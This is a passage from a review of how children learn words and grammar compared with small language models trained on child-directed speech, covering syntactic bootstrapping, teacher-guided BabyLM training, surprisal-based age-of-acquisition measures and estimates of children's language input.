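If grammar grows out of stored expressions, children with larger vocabularies should also have more advanced grammar, and they do. *On the dimensional structure of vocabulary and grammar in early language development* reports a correlation of 0.84 between the number of words children say and their grammar, as measured by the CDI checklist, but only 0.63 between the number of words they say and the number they understand. The 0.84 correlation fits the usage-based view that there is no sharp line between words and grammar, but two separate abilities that strengthen each other could also become this closely correlated.

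In *The separability of early vocabulary and grammar knowledge*, Donnelly, Kidd and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single underlying ability could explain children's scores on both parts of the checklist. Their statistical method allowed for the fact that a child who already knows nearly every listed word can't score much higher on vocabulary, which could make one ability look like two. They found that vocabulary and grammar were separable by age two in two American samples. In combined data from two studies that followed children from about 18 to 30 months, vocabulary and grammar were separable by 18 months under some conditions.

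A strong correlation between vocabulary and grammar across children also doesn't show that progress in one causes progress in the other. Some children may be ahead in both because their parents read to them more. In a 2019 study, Ellen Brinchmann and colleagues tested 217 children three times, a year apart, starting at an average age of four years and three months. They asked whether a child who was ahead of her own usual level in grammar one year made extra progress in vocabulary by the next, and vice versa. Grammar contributed slightly to vocabulary between ages four and five, but they found no contribution from vocabulary to grammar. Reading and books at home seemed to explain some of the correlation across children.

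These results count against the strongest form of the usage-based claim, that vocabulary and grammar are the same thing. They don't rule out the idea that grammar starts from stored expressions, because the children in Brinchmann's study were already well past that stage when it began.

### What a sentence reveals about a verb

In 1990 Lila Gleitman proposed that children use grammar to learn what verbs mean, which she called syntactic bootstrapping. *Reframing linguistic bootstrapping as joint inference using visually-grounded grammar induction models* (2024) contrasts this process with semantic bootstrapping, in which children use what they understand about objects and actions to work out grammatical categories such as noun and verb.

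Letitia Naigles published the classic experiment the same year. Children of about two watched a video in which a duck pushed a rabbit into a squat while both animals waved an arm in circles. Some children heard "The duck is kradding the rabbit", and others heard "The rabbit and the duck are kradding". The children then saw the two actions on separate screens, and a voice told them to find "kradding". Those who had heard the first sentence looked more at the pushing, and those who had heard the second looked more at the waving. All the children had seen the same events, so the difference must have come from the sentences.

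Sentence structure also helps with pairs such as "chase" and "flee", which fit the same scenes. In "The dog is blicking the cat", "blicking" probably means chasing, because the subject of such a sentence is usually the one acting. With verbs of thought, a whole clause often provides the clue. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (Zhu, McCoy and Frank, 2025) gives the example "Let's see if Granny's home!", which someone might say while reaching for the phone. Nothing in the room shows what "see" means, but the clause after it suggests that the verb is about finding something out.

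Adults can use these clues too. In the 1999 silent-video study, people given only the sentence frames, with nonsense in place of the content words, identified 51.7% of the verbs, compared with 15% from video. Verbs such as "want" and "look", among the hardest to guess from video, became the easiest.

Naigles's result counts against the view that two-year-olds' knowledge is tied to particular verbs, because her children had never heard "krad" before. But they may have relied on something simpler than adult grammar. Yael Gertner and Cynthia Fisher found in 2012 that 21-month-olds often took sentences like "The boy and the girl are gorping" to mean that one was acting on the other, as if they mainly noticed that there were two nouns. Usage-based researchers also reply that a looking test can detect knowledge too weak to guide speech. Miriam Dittmar and colleagues found in 2008 that German 21-month-olds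 understood new verbs only after practice with familiar verbs in the same kind of sentence.

### Verbs and sentence frames in language models

A language model is in some ways an ideal test of usage-based theory, because it starts without grammatical rules, learns from particular utterances and is highly sensitive to frequency. But a child uses "more" to get milk, while the model only has to predict where the word will occur. The model has no purpose of its own and no conversational partner whose purposes it could work out.

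Zhu and colleagues tested which information in the text such a model uses to learn verbs. They trained two kinds of network on about 10 million words of speech to children. One, a GPT-2, learned to predict the next word, and the other, a small RoBERTa, learned to fill in hidden words. They trained further copies on two altered versions of the text:

| Version | Example | What remains around "eat" |
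|---|---|---|
| Original | you can eat your supper when it's cooked | Its frame and its usual companions |
| Words replaced | you can eat your one when it's built | Its frame |
| Order shuffled | can when cooked eat it's your you supper | Its usual companions |

RoBERTa then had to predict hidden verbs in ordinary sentences, and GPT-2 had to give a real sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with a different verb. Both did worse after training on either altered version, and worst after training on shuffled text. In GPT-2, shuffling lowered accuracy by nine percentage points for verbs such as "think" and "want", but by only five for physical verbs such as "push". With nouns, replacing the accompanying words did more harm than shuffling. Without this noun result, shuffling might have seemed more harmful simply because it destroys more information.

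Syntactic bootstrapping predicts these differences, but the test itself may have helped to produce them. One item contrasts "if you don't want a new mother" with versions that replace "want" with "listen" or "push". "Listen a new mother" is ungrammatical, so a model could reject it without knowing what either verb means. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they use a word's distribution as a stand-in for its meaning. Their results are good evidence that models learn which frames a verb fits, but weaker evidence that models learn a verb's meaning from those frames, as Naigles's children did with "kradding".

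*Reframing linguistic bootstrapping* comes closer to her experiment because its networks learned from pictures as well as sentences. The networks interpreted new verbs better when they learned grammar and meaning together than when they learned one before the other. Syntactic and semantic bootstrapping may therefore be two results of the same learning process.

### Is speech to children especially good for learning verbs?

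Adults speak to children in short, repetitive sentences. In 2021 Guanghao You and colleagues argued that this makes verb meanings easy to learn without grammar. They trained word2vec, which largely ignores word order, and found in a test of only 32 verbs that speech to children helped it separate verbs that describe causing something from verbs that don't.

Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues ran a broader test in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (May 2026). They trained GPT-2 models on about 10 million words from each of four sources and altered the texts in the same two ways as Zhu and colleagues had. For each source, they made 140,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the main verb, such as "You can sit out here" and "You can try out here". Models trained on unaltered speech to children chose the original sentence 92.9% of the time.

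| Training text | Average sentence length | Fall in accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 4.6 words | 13.0 points |
| Adult conversation | 9.3 words | 12.5 points |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 words | 14.2 points |
| Other written English | 20.4 words | 16.2 points |

For all four sources, shuffling did more damage than replacing words. It harmed models trained on speech to children less than models trained on written text. Their half-point difference from models trained on adult conversation was not statistically significant. Padovani and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably comes from spoken language in general.

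Sentence length may explain part of it. Four words have only 24 possible orders, so shuffling a short sentence often leaves some of it intact, while a shuffled sentence of 20 words is almost unrecognizable. Padovani and colleagues also gave each model a test made from the kind of text it was trained on, and models did well only when the training and test texts matched. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had learned how verbs behave in that kind of text. But the knowledge didn't transfer well to other kinds, whereas a child who learns "sit" from her mother can understand it in a story.

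The models learned to choose verbs before they did well on a grammar test, just as Bunzeck and Zarrieß's character models learned words before syntax. After one pass through the speech to children, accuracy was almost 80% on verbs and under 60% on grammar. This looks like the reverse of syntactic bootstrapping, but the grammar test covered only subject-verb agreement, including hard cases such as "The painter in front of the waiter enjoys". A model could learn from word order that "sit" and "try" fit different sentence frames long before it mastered agreement.

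### Giving the model a teacher

Several groups have tried to give language models the conversational partner they lack, usually by pairing a small model with a larger or better-trained one. In one experiment, models learned words faster, but none of these attempts has shown that interaction helps a model learn more words in the end.

The faster learning comes from Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*. They alternated three steps of ordinary prediction with one step of interaction, in which:

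1. The student model receives the first five tokens of a sentence and completes it.
2. A teacher with the same design, already trained for 100,000 steps, completes the same opening.
3. A third model estimates how many steps of training a model usually needs to write each completion.
4. The program rewards completions that are advanced for the student's stage and adjusts the student to make them more likely.

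The reward is

reward = log(estimated training step / student's actual step)

A student trained for 1,000 steps receives a positive reward for a completion typical of step 10,000 and a negative reward for one typical of step 100.

Ma and colleagues measured how many training steps it took for the surprisal of CDI words to fall halfway from its highest value to its lowest. On text from the BabyLM collection, this took about 850 steps with ordinary training and about 130 with the full method. It took about 300 steps with only the teacher's demonstrations and about 720 with only the student's own attempts. When the teacher avoided 40 chosen words, the student learned those words more slowly.

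But by the end of training, students with and without a teacher had vocabularies of about the same size. The early lead may also overstate how much the students had learned. Surprisal first levels off at about the value that a word's overall frequency predicts, so a model can get much of the way to the halfway point by learning which words are common. The step counts also leave out the training of the teacher and of the third model, which had 7 billion parameters.

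The BabyLM competition added a track for interactive training in 2025. A student model could receive at most 100 million words from outside, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million of its own (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). In the winning entry, *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a student completed stories and a Llama model scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. With less than a million words of interaction, the student got better at telling coherent stories and keeping track of the things in them.

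Its average score on all the competition's tests was 37.6, barely above the 37.3 of the organizers' interactive model. The organizers' best model trained on ordinary text, also limited to 100 million words, scored 43.5. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced the following February that the organizers had merged the interactive track into the ordinary ones, after no interactive entry beat the models in the main track. The competition's test of word learning compares the order in which models and children learn words, so it would not have shown whether interaction taught a model more words.

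One entry did include a lexical decision test. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They then trained it further, either to prefer a child's real reply to a random one or to produce replies that a larger model would rate highly. The first method raised the model's score at picking the real reply from 64.3% to 68.4%, a modest gain on the task it was trained on, and the second lowered it. Lexical decision scores stayed between 39.7% and 41.3% throughout. These scores are below chance, so the test probably favored the invented words, as it had with an earlier subword GPT-2.

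Ongoing feedback may work better than examples alone. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025), a small model gained little from a teacher's fixed demonstrations, but its replies became more relevant and coherent when training also rewarded it for preferring the better of two replies. Its vocabulary did not improve.

### Feedback modeled on real caregivers

*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, September 2026) based its rewards on recorded conversations, making them more like a parent's feedback than a teacher's creativity scores for stories are. Parents rarely correct grammar outright, but they say "huh?" when they can't follow a child and often repeat part of what she said. Liu and colleagues trained separate programs, one for each kind of response, to predict how strongly a caregiver would respond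 to a child's utterance. Small GPT-2 models, already trained on speech to children, then produced utterances and received the predicted response as a reward.

For example, one reward measured how much of the child's sentence structure the caregiver reused. "He runs" has one pair of neighboring word types, pronoun and verb. The reply "She eats too" has that pair and one more, so the score is 1/2. The table shows, in percentage points, how each reward changed the share of utterances that were grammatical for models first trained on 1 million or 10 million words.

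| What the model was rewarded for | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver reuses its sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Caregiver doesn't ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Caregiver acknowledges it ("okay", "yeah") | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Caregiver responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Caregiver stays close to its meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The effect of acknowledgments was not statistically significant. None of the rewards reliably improved the models' scores on BLiMP or a similar grammar test, so the models may have learned to favor safe sentences such as "he is a turtle" without learning new grammar. Liu and colleagues suggest that the last reward backfired because caregivers also stay close to a child's meaning when they rephrase her mistakes.

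With that reward, the models did use more nouns, verbs and other content words than before, and their vocabulary was more varied than with the other kinds of feedback. This resembles findings that children's vocabularies grow faster when caregivers follow what the children are talking about. But the models had a fixed list of at most 5,000 words from their earlier training, and the feedback reached them only as a number, so it could change how often they used a word but could not give them a new one. A child who points at a horse and says "doggie" may hear "That's a horse" and learn both that she was wrong and what the right word is.

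## Which words are learned first

In many languages, the first words that children say include "dog", names for parents, social words such as "hi" and "uh-oh", and foods such as "milk" and "banana". Children differ a great deal in how fast they learn words, but much less in which words they learn first. Researchers can therefore estimate a typical order, look for what explains it, and check whether language models learn words in the same order.

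### What predicts the order in children

Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages*, used CDI checklists for more than 32,000 children learning ten languages, with about 400 words per language. Nobody has recorded what all those children heard, so the researchers measured how adults use each word in transcripts of speech to other children. They also used adults' ratings of the words' meanings, including "babiness", which is how strongly people associate a word with babies and is high for "bib" and "bottle".

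They then estimated how much each property changes the chance that a child knows a word when the other properties stay the same. The table shows the average effects across languages. A positive effect means that more children know words that score high on that property.

| Property of the word | Effect on words understood | Effect on words said |
|---|---|---|
| Number of phonemes | −0.07 | −0.31 |
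| Babiness | 0.19 | 0.08 |

| Property of the word | Average effect across both measures |
|---|---|
| Frequency in speech to children | 0.23 |
| Concreteness | 0.18 |
| Frequency as a whole utterance | 0.17 |
| Average length of the utterances it occurs in | −0.14 |
| Frequency at the end of an utterance | 0.13 |

Each of these effects had the same direction in at least 17 of the 20 analyses (one of words understood and one of words said for each of ten languages). Whether a word is pleasant or exciting made little difference. Babiness mattered most for the youngest children, while frequency and concreteness mattered more as children got older.

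Nine of the ten languages were Indo-European, so the similarities might have come more from the languages being related than from how children learn. Tan, Loukatou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in *Predicting ages of acquisition for children's early vocabulary across 27 languages* (2024), with 83,934 children and added languages such as Korean, Hebrew and Mandarin. In the typical language, children learned a word about a month and a half earlier if it was one standard deviation more frequent, and about a month earlier if it was one standard deviation more concrete. They learned a word later if it tended to appear in longer utterances. Both studies used English speakers' ratings of concreteness and babiness for all the languages, which may make the languages look more alike than they are.

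Short utterances probably help because they leave a child less to work out. *Word Repetition and Isolation are Intertwined in Children’s Early Language Experiences* reports that children learn nouns earlier if their parents often say them alone and repeat them within a short time, as in "Ball! See the ball?" This combination predicted earlier learning even after accounting for how often parents did each separately. For verbs, hearing a word alone and hearing it repeated each predicted earlier learning, but the combination did not improve the prediction.

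### Why frequency can seem not to matter

Frequency had the largest average effect in the ten-language study, but frequency alone predicts almost nothing about the order in which English-speaking children learn words. This is because the most common words are function words such as "the", "of" and "if", which children say late. "If" is more common in speech to children than about 90% of the words on the checklist, but it is among the last they say.

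Suppose three nouns occur 1, 2 and 4 times in every thousand words, and children learn them at 20, 18 and 16 months. Three function words occur 8, 16 and 32 times, and children learn them at 28, 26 and 24 months. Within each class, children learn a word two months earlier if it is twice as common. But someone who graphed all six words together would conclude that children learn common words later.

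Judith Goodman and colleagues found in 2008 that, within each class of English words, children learn frequent words earlier. *From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.59 between a noun's frequency in speech to children and its age of acquisition, across 225 Spanish nouns.

*It's All in the Interaction* (2024) reports that frequency and imageability, the ease with which a word brings an image to mind, each help a child learn a word mainly when the other is also high. This interaction was stronger in younger children, as we would expect if children learn their first words by matching familiar sounds to things they can see.

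What makes a word easy to learn also depends on its class. Braginsky and colleagues found that concreteness was the best predictor for nouns and frequency the best for predicates (verbs, adjectives and adverbs). For function words, the number of phonemes and the length of the surrounding utterance mattered far more than concreteness or frequency. Languages also resembled one another much less in their function words than in their nouns.

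### An age of acquisition for models

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, used surprisal to decide when a model has learned a word. They trained four networks on 852 million tokens of books and Wikipedia. GPT-2 and an LSTM, which is a type of recurrent network, predicted each word from the text before it. BERT and a second LSTM used the text on both sides. For each of 611 CDI words that the tokenizer kept whole, Chang and Bergen then did the following:

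1. They collected up to 512 passages containing the word from text that the networks had not been trained on.
2. At about 200 points in training, they measured the word's surprisal in each passage and took the average.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these averages.
4. They set a cutoff halfway between the surprisal expected from random guessing and the lowest average the network ever reached for that word.
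5. They recorded the training step at which the curve crossed the cutoff, as a logarithm to base 10.

Take an invented word, "zorp", and a network that chooses among 32,768 tokens. Random guessing gives every token a surprisal of 15 bits. Suppose there are only three test passages, with these results:

| Training step | Logarithm of the step | Surprisal in each passage (bits) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
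| 100 | 2 | 15, 15, 15 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 14, 11, 11 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10, 6, 8 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 7, 4, 4 | 5 |

The lowest average is 5 bits, so the cutoff is (15 + 5)/2 = 10 bits. The fitted curve crosses it midway between the second and third rows, at a logarithm of 3.5. The network's age of acquisition for "zorp" is therefore 3.5, or about step 3,200.

The cutoff differs for each word because it depends on how well the network eventually predicts that word. If the average for another word never fell below 11 bits, the network would count as having learned it at 13 bits, when it gave the word a probability of only about 1 in 8,000.

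### Models follow frequency

Word frequency accounted for between 91% and 94% of the variation in when the networks learned words, compared with 1% in English-speaking children. Chang and Bergen also tested four other properties, and the table shows the direction of each effect after allowing for the others.

| Property | Children | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier | Earlier |
| More concrete | Earlier | No clear effect |
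| More letters | Later | Earlier |
| Found in longer sentences | Later | Later in three of the four |
| Variation explained by all the properties, including word class | 43% | 92–95% |

The words that all four networks learned earliest included "a", "and", "of", "the" and "was". The words they learned last included "bib", "crayon", "kitty", "quack" and "yum". Children's earliest words included "ball", "daddy", "moo", "shoe" and "yum".

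The networks learned function words early only because these words are so common. Once they controlled for frequency, Chang and Bergen found that GPT-2 and the one-directional LSTM learned function words and nouns later than verbs and adjectives. In the two networks that used text on both sides of a word, word class made no further difference.

Chang and Bergen conclude from the result for concreteness that children probably learn concrete words early because they see and handle things, or because of how they think about those things. If children learned these words early because the contexts made them easy to predict, a network that learns only from contexts should also learn them early, and these networks did not.

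As in Ma and colleagues' experiment with a teacher, part of the effect of frequency comes from the halfway cutoff. Suppose "zorp" is one in every 1,024 tokens of the training text. A network that ignored context and always gave "zorp" this probability would have a surprisal of 10 bits, exactly the cutoff, and would be credited with learning the word. Chang and Bergen found that all four networks first predicted words from their frequency in this way, then relied on pairs of neighboring words, and later on wider context. For a rare word such as "lollipop", the first stage made the LSTM's predictions worse than random guessing.

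A stricter cutoff should reduce this problem. When Chang and Bergen moved the cutoff from 10% to 90% of the way to the lowest surprisal, nearly every significant effect kept the same direction. The cutoff may matter more for comparisons between training methods. Ma and colleagues also averaged their results over cutoffs from 50% to 95%, and Ficarra and colleagues note that their results depended on the cutoff.

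Another problem is that the models were trained on books and Wikipedia, where words such as "bib" and "quack" are rare. The frequencies of the CDI words in that text had a correlation of only 0.78 with their frequencies in speech to children. The models might therefore have learned "bib" late because of their training text rather than because they learn differently from children.

### Knowing where a word does not belong

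Chang and Bergen's method tests a word only in places where someone used it. Ficarra and colleagues object that a learner also needs to know where a word doesn't belong. A model that gave "ball" a probability of 1/4 after every text would do well after "throw the", with a surprisal of only 2 bits, but it would give "ball" the same probability after "she is very".

They therefore define several measures. Let *q* be the model under test and *p* the language as people use it. As before, *c* is a context and *w* a word. The positive measure is Chang and Bergen's, the average surprisal of the word in contexts where it comes next:

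positive(*w*) = −Σ *p*(*c* | *w*) log *q*(*w* | *c*)

The sum is over all contexts, and *p*(*c* | *w*) is the probability that the context was *c*, given that *w* followed. The negative measure is the average surprisal of the word in contexts where something else comes next:

negative(*w*) = −Σ *p*(*c* | not *w*) log *q*(*w* | *c*)

As a model learns the word, the word's surprisal should fall in the first set of contexts and rise in the second. Nobody can list every context, so Ficarra and colleagues estimated each average from 100 samples.

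A context in which another word came next is not always one where the word would be wrong. If the text says "throw the stick", then "throw the" counts as a negative context for "ball", although "ball" would have been perfectly good there. The reference measure deals with this by comparing the model with a much better one, *r*, for which the researchers used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

reference(*w*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *w*) |log (*q*(*w* | *c*) / *r*(*w* | *c*))|

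If Llama gives "ball" a probability of 1/16 in some context, a model that gives it 1/4 or 1/64 is off by 2 bits. The measure falls to zero only if the two models give the word the same probability in every context. The formula above uses positive contexts, and matching versions use negative contexts or all contexts together. Ficarra and colleagues calculated nine measures in all, including "intrinsic" ones that weight contexts by the tested model's own probabilities instead of by how people use the language.

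Some of these measures rise and fall during training, so a cutoff like Chang and Bergen's would not work. Ficarra and colleagues instead counted a word as learned once its measure stopped changing much from one test to the next. The drawback is that a model can stop improving on a word while still predicting it badly.

### No match with children's order

Ficarra and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on three collections of text: about 600 million words from books, Wikipedia and subtitles; the 100-million-word BabyLM collection; and 29 million tokens of speech to children. They compared the order in which the models learned 305 CDI words with the order in which American children learn them.

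No correlation, positive or negative, was stronger than 0.31. Even a correlation of 0.31 would mean that one order accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the other. The measure that came closest to children's order changed from one collection to the next, so no single measure can be called the right one.

With the largest collection, log frequency alone accounted for 61% of the variation in the positive measure's ages of acquisition, compared with 0.4% for children. Concreteness accounted for 30% of the variation for the model and 26% for children, but the models learned abstract words first, while children learned concrete words first. Chang and Bergen found no clear effect of concreteness. The results differ because this analysis looks at concreteness by itself, and abstract words tend to be common.

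Reducing the influence of frequency didn't make the models more like children. All the properties together accounted for only 8% of the variation in the negative measure, which still did not match the order in which children learn words. This may be because the measure hardly distinguished between words. It put the age of acquisition late in training for all eight examples that Ficarra and colleagues examined closely.

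Training on speech to children did not help either. This weakens the objection that Chang and Bergen's networks differed from children because they learned from Wikipedia, but doesn't remove it. The collection of speech to children was also by far the smallest, so we can't tell from this experiment whether its content or its size explains the result.

### When surprisal does help

In *Predicting Age of Acquisition in Early Word Learning Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Portelance, Degen and Frank (2020) found that surprisal improves predictions of when children learn words. They trained an LSTM on 6.5 million words of speech to children, then calculated each word's average surprisal and used it, together with other properties, to predict the age of acquisition of 314 words. They tested each prediction on a word left out when fitting the statistical model.

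| Information used | Average error in months |
|---|---|
| None (guess the average age for every word) | 2.35 |
| Surprisal | 2.12 |
| Frequency | 2.00 |
| Frequency and the other properties | 1.92 |
| Frequency, the other properties and surprisal | 1.88 |

Adding surprisal to the other predictors reduced the average error by 0.04 months, or about a day, a small but statistically significant improvement. The error fell by about a week for function words and by two or three days for predicates, but predictions for nouns got very slightly worse. Only one of the 50 words whose predictions improved most was a noun, although nouns made up more than half of the words studied.

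Portelance and colleagues think this is because predicates and function words depend on other words for their meaning, which fits the evidence for syntactic bootstrapping. Portelance and other colleagues found the same pattern in *Predicting Age of Acquisition for Children's Early Vocabulary in Five Languages* (2023). Children learned more predictable predicates and function words earlier, even after the researchers allowed for frequency and concreteness, but predictability had no such effect for nouns. Children also tended to say a given predicate earlier in languages where it was more predictable.

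In the Spanish study, which also tested nouns, Portillo López calculated surprisal in two kinds of sentence, using three models trained mostly on adult text. After allowing for frequency and word length, none of the six measures explained more than an extra 1.1% of the variation in children's ages of acquisition, and none of these gains was reliable. But surprisal from one of the models did predict how long 45 Chilean adults looked at words while reading, so it captured something real about Spanish. Surprisal may matter more for processing words people already know than for learning new ones.

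### Why the two results are compatible

Portelance and colleagues' success need not conflict with Ficarra and colleagues' failure, because the two studies used average surprisal to measure different things. Ficarra and colleagues measured when a model's surprisal for a word settles down. Portelance and colleagues measured how high surprisal is at the end of training, which mainly reflects how much the sentences around the word reveal about it.

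If the average surprisal of two words settles at step 3,000, one at 3 bits and the other at 9, Ficarra and colleagues' method counts them as learned at the same time. Portelance and colleagues' method predicts that a child will learn the second word later, because its surprisal is much higher. Chang and Bergen compared the two kinds of score in their own networks. The correlation between a word's lowest surprisal and its age of acquisition in the network was about 0.9, but it fell to between 0.22 and 0.46 after they accounted for word frequency.

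The studies also set different standards. Ficarra and colleagues looked for a direct match between the orders in which models and children learn words, while Portelance and colleagues needed only a small improvement on predictions that already included frequency, concreteness and word class. Researchers can therefore learn something about the speech children hear from a model's surprisal, even if the model doesn't learn words in a childlike order.

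It is unclear why predictable words should be easier to learn. Some theories hold that people learn most from their mistakes, which implies that children should learn words that are often surprising sooner. The results for predicates and function words suggest the opposite. Portillo López cautions that surprisal from a model trained on adult text is a poor guide to what a two-year-old expects.

### Models trained on families' own speech

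Two studies in 2026 made the training data more realistic by using transcripts from BabyView, the collection of head-camera recordings. In *Baby Scale* (March 2026), Feng, Tan and Frank trained separate models on the speech recorded in each of 20 families, and another on all of it. The models' surprisal predicted the children's ages of acquisition no better than word frequency did. This agrees with Portelance and colleagues, who got better predictions from frequency alone than from surprisal alone.

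*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) tested more directly whether the order in which such models learn words helps predict when children learn them. Feng and Frank began with a statistical model that predicted children's ages of acquisition from frequency, concreteness and word class, then added the language models' learning order. They judged the result by AIC, a score that falls as predictions become more accurate and rises with each added predictor. They had decided in advance that AIC must fall by more than 2 to count as an improvement, but it rose by 0.66. After they controlled for the other predictors, the correlation between the models' order and the children's was −0.085.

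Feng and Frank also tested whether a model trained on one child's surroundings could predict which words that child said, using 65 checklists from 20 children. Models trained on a child's own family's speech had an advantage of about 2.3 percentage points in ranking a word she said above one she didn't. A predictor based only on word frequency had an advantage of 3.0 points. When Feng and Frank controlled for frequency, the models had a disadvantage of 1.5 points. The models seem to have learned which words each family uses often, but little else that helps predict what the child learned.

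The whole collection used to train these models contained only 4.67 million words, fewer than most children hear in their first years. Models trained on fuller recordings might do better, though Ficarra and colleagues' models had far more text and didn't match children either.

### Is the comparison fair?

A child's age of acquisition for a word is the age at which half of all children say it, while a model's is the point in training at which a single network has made half of its eventual progress on the word. The share of children who say a word could rise smoothly with age even if each child learned it all at once, so a similar curve for a model is not evidence that children and models learn alike.

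The order in which children start saying words also depends on how hard the words are to pronounce. Braginsky and colleagues found that the number of phonemes in a word mattered about four times as much for when children said it as for when they understood it. Text models don't pronounce words, so they don't have this difficulty. Young children also speak in one or two words at a time, and a child who can say only one word communicates more with "milk" than with "the". Toddlers may therefore know a good deal about "the" long before they say it.

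Comprehension reports avoid some of these problems but have others. A parent can see whether a child looks for the ball when someone mentions it, but it's hard to say what a child would do to show that she understands "of". Braginsky and colleagues suggest that parents everywhere may underreport function words for this reason. The order in which children learn the last words is uncertain too. *Child-oriented word associations improve models of early word learning* describes a set of 5,520 checklists in which 51 of the 672 words had not reached the halfway point by 30 months, the oldest age the checklist covers.

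A language model is trained to predict every token. This strongly favors learning function words first because they are common and follow regular patterns, while learning "yum" barely improves the model's score.

The fact that models learn function words early is therefore weak evidence that they and children differ in how well they know those words. The difference in the effect of concreteness is harder to dismiss. English-speaking children learn words with more concrete meanings earlier, even when parents report what their children understand rather than what they say, so pronunciation can't explain the effect. It also appears among nouns, which parents have less trouble judging whether a child understands. A fairer test would give a model and a child the same task, such as choosing the picture that goes with a word, and compare the order in which each begins to succeed on different words.

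## How fast vocabulary grows and how much input it takes

Language models usually learn from far more language than a child hears. To compare how efficiently the two learn words, researchers need to know how much language each has received.

### How many words children hear

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates how much speech children hear from transcripts of 42 children, to whom adults spoke an average of about 1,537 words an hour. At that rate, a child awake for 12 hours a day would hear about 561,000 words a month, or 20 million by her third birthday. A child one standard deviation below the average would hear about 12 million words by age three, and one a standard deviation above it about 35 million.

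Estimates that include all the speech near a child are higher. In the First 1,000 Days homes, Raviv and colleagues counted 2,670 to 3,806 words an hour, though only during 20-minute stretches of continuous speech. Coral, one of the children, had roughly 10 million words a year spoken around her, which would make about 30 million by age three.

| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Average child by age three, by Frank's estimate | 20 million words |
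| Recordings of each First 1,000 Days child | 6–27 million words |
| Frank's largest GPT-2 training set | 24 million words |
| BabyLM collections | 10 million or 100 million words |
| Many large language models | 1–10 trillion words |

At 561,000 words a month, a child would need almost 150,000 years to hear a trillion words. The table counts each word of training data once, but models often train on the same data repeatedly. Frank's GPT-2 models made 20 passes through theirs.

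### Does overheard speech count?

In some communities adults rarely speak to infants. Recent estimates for Tsimane' children in Bolivia are as low as half a minute of directed speech an hour. At 100 words a minute, a child would hear about 650,000 directed words by age three, a thirtieth of Frank's average. Counting overheard speech could make her total many times higher.

Evidence conflicts on how well toddlers learn words from overheard speech. Several studies of families have found that the amount of speech addressed to toddlers predicts their vocabulary months later, while the amount they overhear does not. But in experiments, 18-month-olds learned new words just as well from overheard speech as from speech addressed to them. The findings may differ because overhearing is easier in a quiet laboratory than at home, or because parents who talk more to their children also help them in other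 ways.

A 2024 study by Ruthe Foushee and Mahesh Srinivasan, *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, tested infants in a Tseltal Maya community in southern Mexico, where mothers carry their babies on their backs for much of the day. The infants understood respectful terms that people there use only to greet adults, so they must have learned these words by overhearing them.

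Other children are another source of speech. In recordings from 26 American families, infants with older siblings heard about half as much speech directed to them as infants without older siblings. Yet *Beyond adult speech* reports only small differences by birth order in the words that children understand. Among 244 words in Wordbank, first-born children learned 59 earlier and later-born children learned 48 earlier, with no difference for the other 137. Schick, Daum and Stoll (2025), in *Input to the Language Learning Infant*, found that infants in Switzerland and the Peruvian Amazon paid more attention to children talking among themselves than to adults doing the same. Paying attention to speech doesn't prove that infants learn from it, but an estimate that counts only what adults say to a child probably leaves out some speech the child learns from.

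### Models trained on one family's speech

Children's input also differs in content. In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues used their models of 20 families' speech to test how much this matters. The transcripts contained 2.8 million tokens in total, ranging from about 1,000 to 726,000 per family.

More data helped with grammar much more than with meaning. On a grammar test where guessing gives 50%, Feng and colleagues' GPT-2 scored 58.1% when trained on the largest set of transcripts from one family and 67.1% when trained on all the families' transcripts. The correlation between its word-similarity scores and people's ratings rose from 0.04 to 0.15, still very weak. Its score on questions about everyday knowledge stayed at chance.

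Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. To find out why, Feng and colleagues tested how well 175 features of the transcripts predicted the scores. The numbers of words spoken by the child and by the caregivers were among the strongest predictors, and these mostly measure the amount of data. Measures of how varied and predictable the word sequences were also predicted the scores well. But with so many features and only 25 training sets, some strong correlations would appear by chance.

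Feng and Frank later measured the differences between homes more directly by training separate models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. On average, a model's surprisal was 0.77 bits per word lower for new speech from its own home than for speech from other homes, which is equivalent to giving each word about 1.7 times the probability. Words missing from a model's training sample accounted for about 95% of this advantage but made up only 6% of the words tested. Many were probably names or terms peculiar to one household. The models' grammar scores varied little from home to home.

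### Why vocabulary can speed up by itself

Many toddlers learn words slowly at first, then much faster during their second year. Psychologists call this the vocabulary spurt, and some have attributed it to a change in the child, such as the discovery that things have names.

Accumulator models offer a simpler explanation of the vocabulary spurt. Each time a child hears a word, its count goes up, and she has learned the word when the count reaches a threshold. In 2007 Bob McMurray showed that such a model produces a spurt if the child learns many words at the same time and few of them are very easy.

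Suppose a child hears each of 100 words ten times a month. Ten of the words take 100 hearings to learn, 30 take 150, and 60 take 200.

| Months of listening | Hearings of each word | New words since the previous row | Total vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 150 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 200 | 60 | 100 |

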